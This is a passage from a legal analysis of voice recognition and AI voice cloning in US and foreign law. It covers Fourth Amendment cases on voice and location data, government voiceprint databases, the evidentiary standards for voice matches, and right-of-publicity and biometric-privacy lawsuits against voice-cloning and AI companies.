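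The Supreme Court ruled against Dionisio in 1973 (*United States v. Dionisio*). Justice Potter Stewart distinguished the content of a conversation, which can be private, from the speaker's tone and manner, which other people hear all the time. Stewart wrote that nobody can reasonably expect to keep the sound of their voice secret, any more than they can expect that their face "will be a mystery to the world". The Court also rejected Dionisio's claim under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves, because investigators wanted the sample only for its physical properties.

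*Dionisio* is still the law, so a grand jury can make a suspect provide a voice sample. But the investigators in that case had a short list of people and a particular set of calls. They could not have taken one sample and searched millions of other recordings for the same voice. Strangers on a bus may hear a passenger's voice, but they don't learn the passenger's name or where else that person has spoken.

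### Location records: *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court has protected records of people's movements, even though passers-by can see where someone goes, just as they can hear how someone sounds. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) (unrelated to Shannon Carpenter's suit against McDonald's), police investigating a series of robberies got seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search. Following a suspect for days used to be so expensive that police rarely did it. With phone records, they could cheaply reconstruct anyone's past movements, including those of people whom nobody had suspected at the time.

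*Carpenter* also narrowed the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business, such as a bank. The majority considered location records far more revealing than bank records or lists of dialed numbers. It thought people do not really choose to share their location, because phones record it automatically and few people can manage without a phone.

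In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to an investigation that began without a suspect. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 meters of the building. Google first supplied data on 19 users without their names. The police then requested two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

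NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the central issue as whether obtaining a few hours of location data counts as a search. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices rejected the government's argument that it does not. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them that the Fourth Amendment applies however much or little the government learns, especially when officials can select the hours they want from an "all-encompassing database". It did not matter that the defendant, Chatrie, had turned on Google's location tracking himself, because in Kagan's view people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things with a phone.

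The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so it left open the hardest question about searching many people's data at once. Chatrie argued that Google had to look through the records of some 500 million users to find the few near the credit union. He compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain something illegal. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that if courts accept that argument, they would also have to prohibit other "reverse searches", such as asking Google who had looked up a particular poison. The ruling also does not address whether the government can buy revealing data from a broker.

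Winning on the Fourth Amendment may not help Chatrie, because courts can still admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police reasonably relied on the warrant. A court upheld Timothy Carpenter's conviction for a similar reason.

#### What the location cases mean for recordings

*Chatrie* probably protects many voice recordings that people keep with technology companies. Kagan compared location records to emails, photographs and calendars, which users see as their own even though Google stores them. Voicemails and voice memos are much like these. Police would almost certainly need a warrant to get a million voicemail boxes from a phone company and search them for one speaker, and probably no judge could issue a warrant that broad.

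A retailer's recordings of its customer service calls are a harder case. Callers cannot open, edit or delete them, and have usually heard an announcement that the call is being recorded. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would protect data as property, noted that Chatrie could edit and delete his location history and that it was his information under Google's terms. Under that approach, a recording that only the retailer controls looks more like the retailer's property, which the retailer could voluntarily give to the police.

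Where a company stores its data can limit police access more than the law does. In July 2025 Google moved location history from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Likewise, a manufacturer that keeps voice embeddings on its customers' devices, as Samsung does with face templates, has no central database for the police to demand.

### Whether each voice query is a search

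*Chatrie* is of little help when an agency already has the recordings. A prison that records inmates' calls or a police department with old interview tapes only has to run the software and does not need to demand anything from a company.

The legal writers Deskus and Fattal propose treating each query of a voice database as a separate search. The government would then have to justify every attempt to match a voice, even if it had collected the recordings lawfully. This would close the gap that wiretap law leaves when someone searches an archive years later. It would also bring American law closer to the EU's AI Act, which requires approval for police searches of old recordings.

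The law on intelligence databases gives their approach some support. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a terrorism case, the federal appeals court in New York considered the FBI's searches of messages that the National Security Agency (NSA) had already collected. It held that each query had to be reasonable in itself. But those queries retrieved the content of written messages, while a voice query can work without revealing what anyone said.

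Another writer, Nam, argues that the factors the Supreme Court used in *Carpenter* fit voice recognition badly. A phone logs its location all day without its owner doing anything, whereas a voice is recorded only when someone speaks near a microphone that is recording. One voice match also reveals much less than a week of movements. It may show only that someone the police already know left a threatening voicemail.

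*Dionisio* is the best reply to Deskus and Fattal. A detective who plays a lawful recording and recognizes the speaker has not conducted a search, because the speaker had no right to keep the sound of their voice secret. Software that makes the same comparison reveals the same fact. Courts have reasoned similarly about DNA, which people expose far less willingly than their voices. In *Boroian v. Mueller* (2010), the federal appeals court in Boston held that the government does not conduct a new search each time it compares a lawfully obtained DNA profile with others in its database.

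That reply is convincing for some voice searches but not for others. If the police compare one anonymous ransom call with the voices of 200 people they have interviewed, they learn who made that call, much as they would from a fingerprint. If they instead search ten years of recordings from emergency lines, prison phones and public meetings for a known activist's voice, they get a history of where the activist was, whom the activist spoke to and when. That history is close to what troubled the Court in *Carpenter*, and the activist never exposed it to anyone who heard them speak.

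Courts might find it hard to base a rule on this distinction, because Kagan also wrote that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds. The activist may turn out to be on only one recording. A better test would consider how much the database could reveal about a person, which an agency can know before it runs the query.

If every query required a warrant, police with an anonymous ransom call would have to show a fair probability that the kidnapper was in the database without knowing who the kidnapper is. Judges would have to refuse most such requests or lower the standard. A rule that allowed queries only for serious crimes and with an independent official's approval might work better, but legislators are better placed than judges to write one.

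The table shows how these rulings would probably apply. Only the first answer is settled.

| What officials do | Is it a search? |
|---|---|
| Make a suspect give a voice sample to a grand jury | No, under *Dionisio* |
| Demand customers' voicemails from a phone company | Almost certainly, after *Chatrie* |
| Compare one anonymous call with voices the police lawfully hold | Probably not |
| Look for one person's voice across years of stored recordings | Unsettled, with a good argument that it is |
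| Buy recordings or voiceprints from a data broker | Unsettled, and *Chatrie* does not address it |

### Voice recognition at the NSA

Intelligence agencies began searching for people by voice long before the technology was cheap. The NSA was using automatic speaker recognition by 2003, according to classified documents from 2004 to 2012 that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked and the news site The Intercept reported on in 2018. Analysts made voiceprints of Osama bin Laden and other Al Qaeda leaders, and used the software to check that a recording was of Saddam Hussein.

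By 2006 an NSA program called Voice in Real Time could identify the speaker, language, gender and dialect of an intercepted call and alert analysts when a call met their criteria. When Iran's president visited New York for a United Nations meeting in 2007, the NSA got legal authorization to target the phones of as many of the 143 Iranian delegates as it could. It then used speaker recognition to pick out the calls of the foreign minister and other important people. After some targets began to disguise their voices electronically, the agency used software to look for unnatural speech. The software scanned more than a million pieces of audio and found at least 80 altered voices in Yemen.

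One of the memos concerns Ronald Pelton, a former NSA analyst who phoned the Soviet embassy in 1980 and sold secrets for years before anyone identified him. In 2006 the agency matched old recordings of Pelton with one another, and according to the memo, the technology could have led to an earlier arrest. But matching two anonymous calls shows only that the same person made both. To name Pelton, the FBI would have needed a recording known to be his. The NSA might have had one because he had worked there, and according to the same memo, the agency was using voice matching to look for spies among its staff.

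According to minutes from 2008, analysts at the British agency GCHQ had set up a voice system to follow people involved in the Afghan drug trade. They later ran it on the phone traffic of an entire zip code to find more targets. Because the software was already in place, they could search for voices among everyone in the area with little extra work.

The documents do not show whether the NSA made voiceprints of ordinary Americans. The law is unclear because American surveillance rules protect the content of a call more strongly than metadata, such as the number dialed. Andrew Clement, a computer scientist who studies surveillance, told The Intercept that the NSA seems to treat anything an algorithm can derive from content as metadata. Timothy Edgar, a former civil liberties official in the intelligence community, doubted that the government would make this argument about voices, since an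 agency has to collect and analyze a call's content before it can compute a voiceprint. Edgar has the better argument about collection, but it does not settle what the agency can do with a voiceprint after it has lawfully collected the call. The government can cite *Dionisio* to argue that the sound of a voice alone is not private.

Edgar also pointed out that speaker recognition can protect privacy, because analysts who can pick out one target's voice don't have to listen to everyone else. But the software still has to process every call to find the target, and an agency that wants to recognize a person on any phone has a reason to collect as many calls as possible.

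### Voiceprints of prisoners and the people they call

American prisons have built voice databases from calls they already record. In January 2019, journalists George Joseph and Debbie Nathan reported that prisons and jails in several states had enrolled hundreds of thousands of incarcerated people. The software checks who is on a call and finds other calls with the same voice, which helps staff catch prisoners who use someone else's phone account. Some jurisdictions restricted phone access for people who refused to enroll, and others enrolled people without telling them.

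New York's system also analyzed the voices of people outside prison to find those who regularly spoke to several inmates. Prisoners have few privacy rights on a prison phone, but the family and friends they call keep all of theirs. Those people may consent to being recorded by staying on the line after the usual announcement, but it is much less clear that they also agree to let the prison recognize their voices on every later call.

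A relative would probably struggle to challenge this in court. The prison lawfully holds the recordings, the sound of a voice is not protected under *Dionisio*, and BIPA does not cover the prison or, probably, the vendor's work for it. Yet this use is close to the tracking in *Carpenter*, since it shows whom an innocent person knows and how often they talk. Under Deskus and Fattal's proposal, the prison would have to justify searching its archive for the relative's voice. A simpler rule would let prisons verify inmates' voices but require them to delete any embedding of the other person's voice when the call ends.

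### The Homeland Security proposal

Immigration officials usually collect photographs, fingerprints and signatures. The Department of Homeland Security's proposed rule *Collection and Use of Biometrics by U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services*, published on November 3, 2025, would let them require many more biometrics, including voice prints, palm prints, eye images and DNA. The rule defines biometrics as measurable biological or behavioral characteristics.

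The rule would apply to almost everyone connected with an immigration application, at any age, unless the department exempted them. That would include American citizens who sponsor a relative, but not the lawyers who file the forms. The department also plans "continuous immigration vetting", under which it could require immigrants to submit biometrics again at any time until they became citizens. If officials rejected an application because of unclassified information from a biometric check, they would generally have to tell the applicant and allow a reply.

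EPIC, a Washington research group, urged the department to withdraw the rule in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). According to EPIC, the department gives four uses for voice matching: online applications, calls to its help lines, remote interviews, and preventing fraud and protecting national security. EPIC objects that none of these explains why officials need voices as well as fingerprints and photographs. Under the department's own privacy principles, it should collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose and keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. "National security" is so broad a purpose that it hardly limits what the department can collect or how long it can keep it.

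EPIC also warns that agencies find new uses for data once they have it. It cites reports that immigration officers identified people in the field with a face recognition system built to check travelers at the border. The same could happen with voices. The department says that it can share biometrics with other law enforcement agencies, and if courts apply the reasoning of *Boroian*, those agencies could run later comparisons without a warrant. An American who sponsored a spouse's visa might then be in a database that the police search to identify an anonymous caller.

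The department wants to collect biometrics from children so that it can link their records to those they have as adults, and voice prints are particularly unsuited to this. A child's voice changes with puberty, and even adults' voices become harder to match after a year. The department concedes that some biometrics are less accurate for children, but its main example is the face, and it suggests addressing the problem by collecting new images more often. For voices, that would mean recording children repeatedly for years to maintain a link that fingerprints provide more reliably.

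The department has a stronger case for using voice identification on its help lines, since callers cannot give a fingerprint over the phone, but it could limit this to callers who volunteer. Britain's tax office got into trouble for not giving callers a clear way to refuse, whereas the American proposal would let officials make a voice print a condition of applying. The Fourth Amendment is unlikely to prevent this, because *Dionisio* allows the government to compel a voice sample even from someone who has not asked it for anything.

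Public comments closed on January 2, 2026. The proposal imposes no new duties until the department publishes a final rule, which could differ from the draft and would probably face lawsuits. Congress could also take the decision away from the agency. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require Congress to authorize federal biometric systems explicitly. Congress has so far passed no general statute on how the government may use voiceprints.

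### Voice matches as evidence

Police can use a voice match as a lead without proving that the method is reliable. To present the match at a federal trial, prosecutors must show under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 that an expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. Judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether other scientists have reviewed it and generally accept it. Courts in some states mainly consider general acceptance.

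Expert voice identification has fared poorly under these tests. From the 1960s, examiners compared spectrograms by eye and testified that two "voiceprints" came from the same person. California's Supreme Court rejected such evidence in *People v. Kelly* (1976) because the prosecution had not shown that scientists generally accepted the technique. In 1979, a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody knew the error rates under realistic conditions and urged great caution in using the comparisons in court. The FBI continued to use them to guide investigations but did not let its examiners testify about them.

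Modern software is a major improvement because researchers can measure its errors on millions of comparisons. But an error rate measured on one kind of recording is a poor guide to the error rate on another. *United States v. Libby*, a prosecution over a hoax distress call to the Coast Guard, involved a kind of recording that is especially hard to compare. A distress call is typically short and tense, and a marine radio strips out part of the sound, while a suspect's known sample may come from a calm interview in a quiet room. Even the leading models make far more errors when the genre of the recording changes. Before telling a jury that two such voices match, an analyst should therefore have tested the method on radio calls from known speakers.

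The way an expert states the result matters too. Many forensic scientists prefer a likelihood ratio to a declaration that two voices match. It compares how probable the observed similarity would be if the same person spoke on both recordings with how probable it would be if different people did:

$$\text{odds after the comparison}=\text{likelihood ratio}\times\text{odds before it}$$

Suppose the likelihood ratio for a hoax call is 100. If only 12 people had access to the radio and each was equally likely to have made the call, the voice evidence raises the probability that the suspect made it from about 8% to 90%. If 10,000 people could have made it, the probability is still only about 1%. The expert can testify about the ratio, but the number of possible callers depends on the rest of the evidence. A jury that hears only the word "match" may not realize how much that number matters, particularly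 if the police found the suspect by searching a large database, where false matches can easily outnumber the correct one.

Prosecutors often don't need an expert to identify a voice. Under Rule 901, anyone who has heard a person speak can identify that person's voice on a recording, and courts require very little familiarity. A detective who interviewed a suspect for an hour may be able to tell the jury that a recorded voice is the suspect's, although nobody has measured how often that detective is wrong. Software with a known error rate can therefore face a stricter test than the detective does. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would apply Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, but it would not change the rule for human listeners.

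Most voice matches will probably never be subject to either test. If a match leads the police to a suspect and they find the suspect's fingerprints or messages, the prosecution can rely on those and leave the match out. The defense may not learn that the police used software to find the suspect, or how many other people it ranked nearly as high. People whom the police question and release are even less likely to find out, because there is no trial. Agencies could reduce this problem by recording every query and its results, and by telling defendants when a voice search led to them.

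## Voice cloning and the right to one's own voice

Laws on voice identification matter little once someone uses a recording to make new speech. Some plaintiffs have brought biometric claims against the makers of AI models, but the main American protection against an unwanted clone is still the right of publicity. Judges first applied that right to voices in cases about famous singers, when copying a voice meant hiring an imitator.

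### Famous voices and deliberate imitation

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a television commercial for Ford. Midler didn't do commercials, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of her former backup singers. At the trial, company officials conceded that they had told Hedwig to imitate Midler (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Company*, Judge Noonan (1988) found that Midler had a claim under California's common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions. The claim applies when someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court expressly declined to ban every imitation of a voice in advertising. Copyright law did not help Midler, because the agency had a license for the song and copyright does not protect the sound of a voice.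 California's publicity statute did not help her either, because the commercial used Hedwig's voice. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

Tom Waits won much more in 1992, when the Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages over a Frito-Lay radio advertisement in which another singer copied his gravelly style. Waits believed that musicians should never make commercials. The advertisement also falsely implied his endorsement, as WIPO's *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Indentity be Protected under U.S. Law?* (2007) explains, so he also won a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute.

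Intent was fairly easy to prove in both cases, because an advertiser that pays for a vocal imitation wants the resemblance. It is harder to prove when a company picks a synthetic voice from many candidates and says the likeness is a coincidence.

David Greene, a former host of the radio program *Morning Edition*, is suing Google over a voice in its NotebookLM tool, which can turn a user's documents into a conversation between two synthetic podcast hosts. Greene alleges that the default male host, "Charlie", has his tone, cadence and mannerisms, and that he learned of the resemblance from journalists and users, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026).

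Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports that the complaint cites a forensic analysis that found, with 53% to 60% confidence, that Google trained the voice on Greene's recordings. That evidence is weak, but Greene may not need it, because he alleges that Google deliberately made Charlie sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used", as quoted in *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026). Under *Midler*, emails about how Google chose and directed the actor could matter more than any acoustic comparison. If Google only wanted a warm public-radio voice and hired someone who naturally has one, Greene's case is much weaker.

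Greene is also suing under the statute that did not help Midler. He can argue that the product contains his own voice if Charlie is a clone of him, but if Charlie is a clone of the actor, the voice is someone else's, as Hedwig's was in Midler's case.

Google moved the case to federal court in March 2026, but Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court in July. He held that federal copyright law did not displace Greene's claims, because they concern how the output sounds rather than which recordings Google used for training, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google suffers another legal setback* (2026). That distinction helps broadcasters and actors, whose employers or clients often own the copyright in their recordings. In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a complaint would fail even if its facts were true. The case can now proceed, according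 to Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026).

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, New York voice actors who are not celebrities, both sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. In 2019 a client paid Sage $400 for recordings that the client described as test scripts for radio ads, for internal use only. In 2020 another client paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings for "research purposes only" and promised not to use them for anything else. According to the actors, the clients were a co-founder and an employee of Lovo, a company that sells synthetic narration by subscription.

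In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and that Kyle Snow appeared to be the software's default voice. Lovo also offered celebrity soundalikes with names such as "Barack Yo Mama", according to Brittain (2024). When the actors complained, Lovo replied that it had permission and that sales of the clones were negligible.

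They sued in May 2024. In July 2025, Judge Oetken assumed their allegations were true and decided which claims could go ahead (*Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, 2025).

#### Why the trademark and most copyright claims failed

Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark, even if its owner isn't a celebrity. But a trademark mainly identifies where a product comes from, and a voice actor's voice is the product itself. He compared the case to one about photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar, which showed what the calendar contained, not who had made it.

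He also considered a new voice actor who happens to sound like Lehrman. Trademark law does not require intent, so under the actors' theory Lehrman could have sued that person too. This result is a good reason to keep trademark law out of most disputes between voice actors. The rule in *Midler* avoids the problem because it requires deliberate imitation. The actors' separate false advertising claim failed largely because Lovo openly sold its voices as clones.

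Copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds themselves. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely, so the clones did not infringe. Because Lovo's customers had not infringed, the claim that Lovo had contributed to infringement also failed. Oetken dismissed the claim about training too, because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training involves, but he let them amend it.

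Sage kept one copyright claim, over a few seconds of her real recording that Lovo had played to investors and posted on YouTube. She had no copyright claim over the software that could say anything in her voice.

#### Why the New York claims survived

Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law prohibits using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and section 51 lets that person sue. In 2021 legislators added section 50-f, which expressly covers digital replicas of the dead. Lovo argued that this made replicas of the living legal. Oetken disagreed, reasoning that legislators did not need to mention the living because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait. The actress Lindsay Lohan had brought that case over a video game character.

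The invented names did not protect Lovo either. Oetken distinguished copying a whole voice from borrowing attributes such as tone or pitch, and colleagues had sworn that they recognized the actors. Under this test, a company could probably avoid section 51 by mixing several actors' embeddings until listeners no longer recognized any of them, even though the actors' recordings had contributed to the product.

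The one-year deadline for suing is another weakness. The year normally starts when the defendant first publishes the material, even if the victim finds out later. Lovo had presented Sage's clone to investors in 2020, four years before she sued. Oetken let the claim continue because the software kept producing new clips, which could count as new publications. A person whose clone appears in a single old advertisement could not use that argument.

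The consumer protection claim concerned Lovo's promise that paying subscribers would get full commercial rights to the voices. Oetken noted that subscribers could themselves be liable under sections 50 and 51, so the promise was misleading. The actors could sue as competitors who had lost business because of it. In New York, both the toolmaker and its customers may therefore be liable for a clone.

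The contract claims survived because, before delivering their recordings, the actors had messaged the client to ask how it would use them. Lovo objected that the messages did not identify it, but Oetken held that a screen name can serve as a signature. The fraud claim failed, partly because New York compensates victims of fraud for money they lost, not for what they might have earned. Someone whose podcast or voicemail is used to make a clone will usually have no such messages.

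#### The case since July 2025

The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. In September Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the revised training claim. Lovo argued that the complaint still did not describe any copying of actual sounds, according to MLex's *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors* (2025).

Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Oetken paused the case on May 28, 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on Lovo's motion. The company estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The actors had hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission, and $245,224 divided among them would leave each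 person with little. Other judges can still follow the 2025 ruling, though it does not bind them.

### State laws on digital replicas

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was the first state statute to address AI voice clones directly. It protects everyone, not just performers, and its definition of a voice includes a simulation, so it would be no defense that a machine or another singer made the sound. The act applies to advertising and to anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public knowing that the person did not authorize it, even if nobody is selling anything. News, commentary and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

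The act also covers software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. A website that offers clones of named singers clearly fits. The maker of a general tool that copies any voice from a short sample can argue that the tool's main purpose is lawful narration, even if many customers misuse it.

New York and California have focused on performers and the dead. Since January 2025, both states have restricted contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. These rules would have done little for Lehrman and Sage, who never agreed to any replica.

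California also requires the heirs' consent to use a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as news, parody and documentaries. The protection lasts 70 years after death, and a violation costs at least $10,000. California's ordinary publicity statute sometimes gives living people weaker protection, because it covers only commercial uses and sets a minimum of $750.

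| Law | Whom it protects | Against what | Whether the toolmaker is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California common law (*Midler*) | People with distinctive, widely known voices | Deliberate imitation to sell a product | If it uses the imitation to sell its own product |
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Any living person whom listeners can recognize | Use in advertising or trade without written consent | If it sells or advertises with the clone |
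| New York, section 50-f | Performers who died while living in New York | Certain unauthorized replicas, for 40 years after death | Not for supplying the software alone |
| California's rule on replicas of the dead | People whose identity had commercial value when they died | Replicas in films and recordings, for 70 years after death | Not for supplying the software alone |
| New York and California contract rules | Performers who sign contracts | Vague clauses that allow replicas | No |
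| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Everyone, including for at least ten years after death | Advertising and knowing publication without authorization | If the tool's primary purpose is unauthorized replicas |

### The NO FAKES Act

S. 4591, a bill in Congress, would create a national right over digital replicas. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes it as protecting the voice and visual likeness of all Americans from unauthorized AI clones. People would not need to be famous or show that the clone advertised anything. The 2025 version would have let the right pass to a person's heirs and made companies liable for tools designed primarily to produce unauthorized replicas.

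The NO FAKES Act would require online platforms to remove unauthorized replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), published days before the committee voted, reports that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints.

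Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, argues that AI should not give scammers and predators "a free pass" to exploit people's voices. She says students and other ordinary people need protection as much as artists do. The Recording Academy, which represents musicians, also supports the bill. There is a good case for a national rule because state publicity rights differ widely and a clone posted in one state can spread to the others within minutes.

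The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized the 2025 version of the bill. It warned that platforms facing large penalties would take down lawful parody and criticism rather than risk a lawsuit, as already happens with copyright complaints. It objected that the bill targeted tools as well as harmful uses, and made it too easy for someone who complained to get a subpoena identifying an anonymous speaker. EFF also thought only the largest platforms could afford the required filters.

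A filter can recognize another copy of a removed file without analyzing who is speaking. To catch new clones of the same person, it would need to run speaker recognition on every upload, including recordings of people who never complained. A law against cloning could therefore require platforms to search all uploads for people by voice. The search would also find genuine recordings of the person and recordings of people who sound similar. Limiting the filtering duty to copies of a removed file would avoid this, but anyone could then evade the filter by generating a new clip.

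The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026, in a vote that Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports was unanimous. On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, calls it her signature bill, a description that fits the NO FAKES Act. If the NO FAKES Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

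### Rulings in China and Germany

Courts elsewhere have protected people from voice clones by applying general personality rights. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor surnamed Yin, who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company owned the copyright in the recordings and gave them to a software developer, which turned Yin's voice into a text-to-speech product. The court held that Yin's right to her voice covers an AI version if the public, or people in the field, can recognize her from it. It also held that owning the copyright in the recordings did not give the company permission to clone her voice.

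The court ordered the company and the developer to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, but did not make businesses pay if they had distributed or used the product without being at fault. Under Oetken's reading of New York law, Lovo's subscribers risked liability even though Lovo had promised them full rights. The Chinese approach seems fairer, since a customer who buys a voice called "Kyle Snow" has no practical way to check where it came from.

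In August 2025 a regional court in Berlin ruled against a YouTuber who had used a clone of a well-known dubbing actor's voice in two videos. It awarded the actor €4,000, based on what a license would have cost. This method works well for professionals because they have a usual fee, but someone who has never sold their voice would struggle to prove what a license was worth.

### Clones in fraudulent calls

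In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act generally bans calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has consented. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden calls, $6 million under a different law, which restricts disguising the number a call comes from.

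Courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a case about junk faxes, the Court held that the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 act does not bind a trial judge in a private suit. A company sued over AI calls can therefore argue that Congress had only recordings and robotic voices in mind.

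That argument will probably fail, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. An AI agent's ability to hold a conversation should not matter, since the act concerns the voice and not whether it responds. It is less clear how the act applies to a criminal who speaks live through software that makes them sound like someone else, because a human chooses every word but the victim hears a synthetic voice.

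The act is a poor remedy for voice cloning. It protects the recipients of calls rather than the people whose voices are copied. If recipients have agreed to automated calls from a company, the act does not stop the company from using a clone of a stranger's voice. Fraudsters are already committing a serious crime, so liability of $500 per call is unlikely to deter them. A grandmother tricked into sending money by a clone of her grandson's voice has a good claim against the caller but may never find out who it was.

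### People whose voices have no market value

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police concluded that the school's athletic director had made it with AI. The athletic director accepted conviction without admitting guilt, and in April 2025 he received four months in jail for disrupting the school's operations, an offense unrelated to the principal's right to his own voice.

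Most publicity laws would not have helped the principal. His voice was not famous, so he could not have relied on *Midler*. The recording did not advertise anything, so New York's sections 50 and 51 would not have applied. Tennessee's ELVIS Act probably would have applied, because it covers knowing publication without a commercial purpose. In most states, the best claim is defamation, which requires a false statement that harms someone's reputation. That would cover a fake racist rant, but not a cloned voice reading a harmless message without the person's consent.

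The table shows how someone with an ordinary voice might fare in several situations. The answers are inferences from the laws and rulings.

| How someone uses the clone | Best claim in the United States | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To narrate an advertisement, or as a voice for sale | Publicity law in states such as New York | Listeners must recognize the person, who may have lost little money |
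| In a fake recording that damages the person's reputation | Defamation, or the ELVIS Act in Tennessee | Proving who made it |
| To ask a relative for money | Fraud or robocall law | The claim mostly belongs to the relative, and the caller is hard to find |
| In a harmless but unwanted message posted online | The ELVIS Act in Tennessee, and probably nothing in most other states | The person has no commercial or reputational loss |

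In the first situation, fame matters less than it used to. Oetken's ruling suggests that testimony from people who know the voice can be enough in New York, which an ordinary person could get from family and coworkers. But New York sets no minimum award, so a lawyer has little reason to take the case of someone whose voice has never earned anything. BIPA addresses this problem by awarding $1,000 for a voiceprint without proof of loss.

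Congress has acted faster on images than on voices. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover audio alone.

A narrower right than the one in the NO FAKES Act could close much of the gap. Legislators could let people recover a fixed sum from anyone who knowingly publishes a clone of their voice that listeners would take for genuine. This would cover the Pikesville recording but not obvious parody, which would answer part of EFF's objection. But a clearly labeled clone would remain legal even if it used someone's voice to say things they found humiliating. Banning labeled clones would protect dignity better, but it would give politicians a way to suppress satire.

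## Lawsuits over voices used to train AI models

Publicity law mainly helps people whose voices listeners can recognize in a clone. It offers little to a narrator whose recordings helped train a model that usually speaks in other voices. Since October 2025, musicians, journalists and narrators have sued AI companies under BIPA, Illinois's biometric privacy act. They argue that training a model on recordings extracts the speakers' voiceprints, so the companies needed a signed release from every speaker.

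### Who is suing

In October 2025 a group of independent musicians sued the companies behind Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written prompts. Loevy & Loevy's *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025) and the *Woulard v. Udio Complaint* (2025) accuse the companies, in almost the same words, of exploiting voiceprints "derived from human performances". Bloomberg Law's *Indie Artists File IP Lawsuit Over Another AI Music Platform* (2025) reports that musicians sued the makers of Mureka, another song generator, in December. A suit against Google over its music model, Lyria, followed in 2026.

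In May 2026, Illinois journalists, podcasters, audiobook narrators and voice actors filed a larger group of suits. Their law firm, Loevy & Loevy, lists the defendants as Adobe, Google and its parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. Ross Kimbarovsky, one of the firm's lawyers, said the companies know "exactly how to build consent systems that comply with BIPA", according to Capitol News Illinois.

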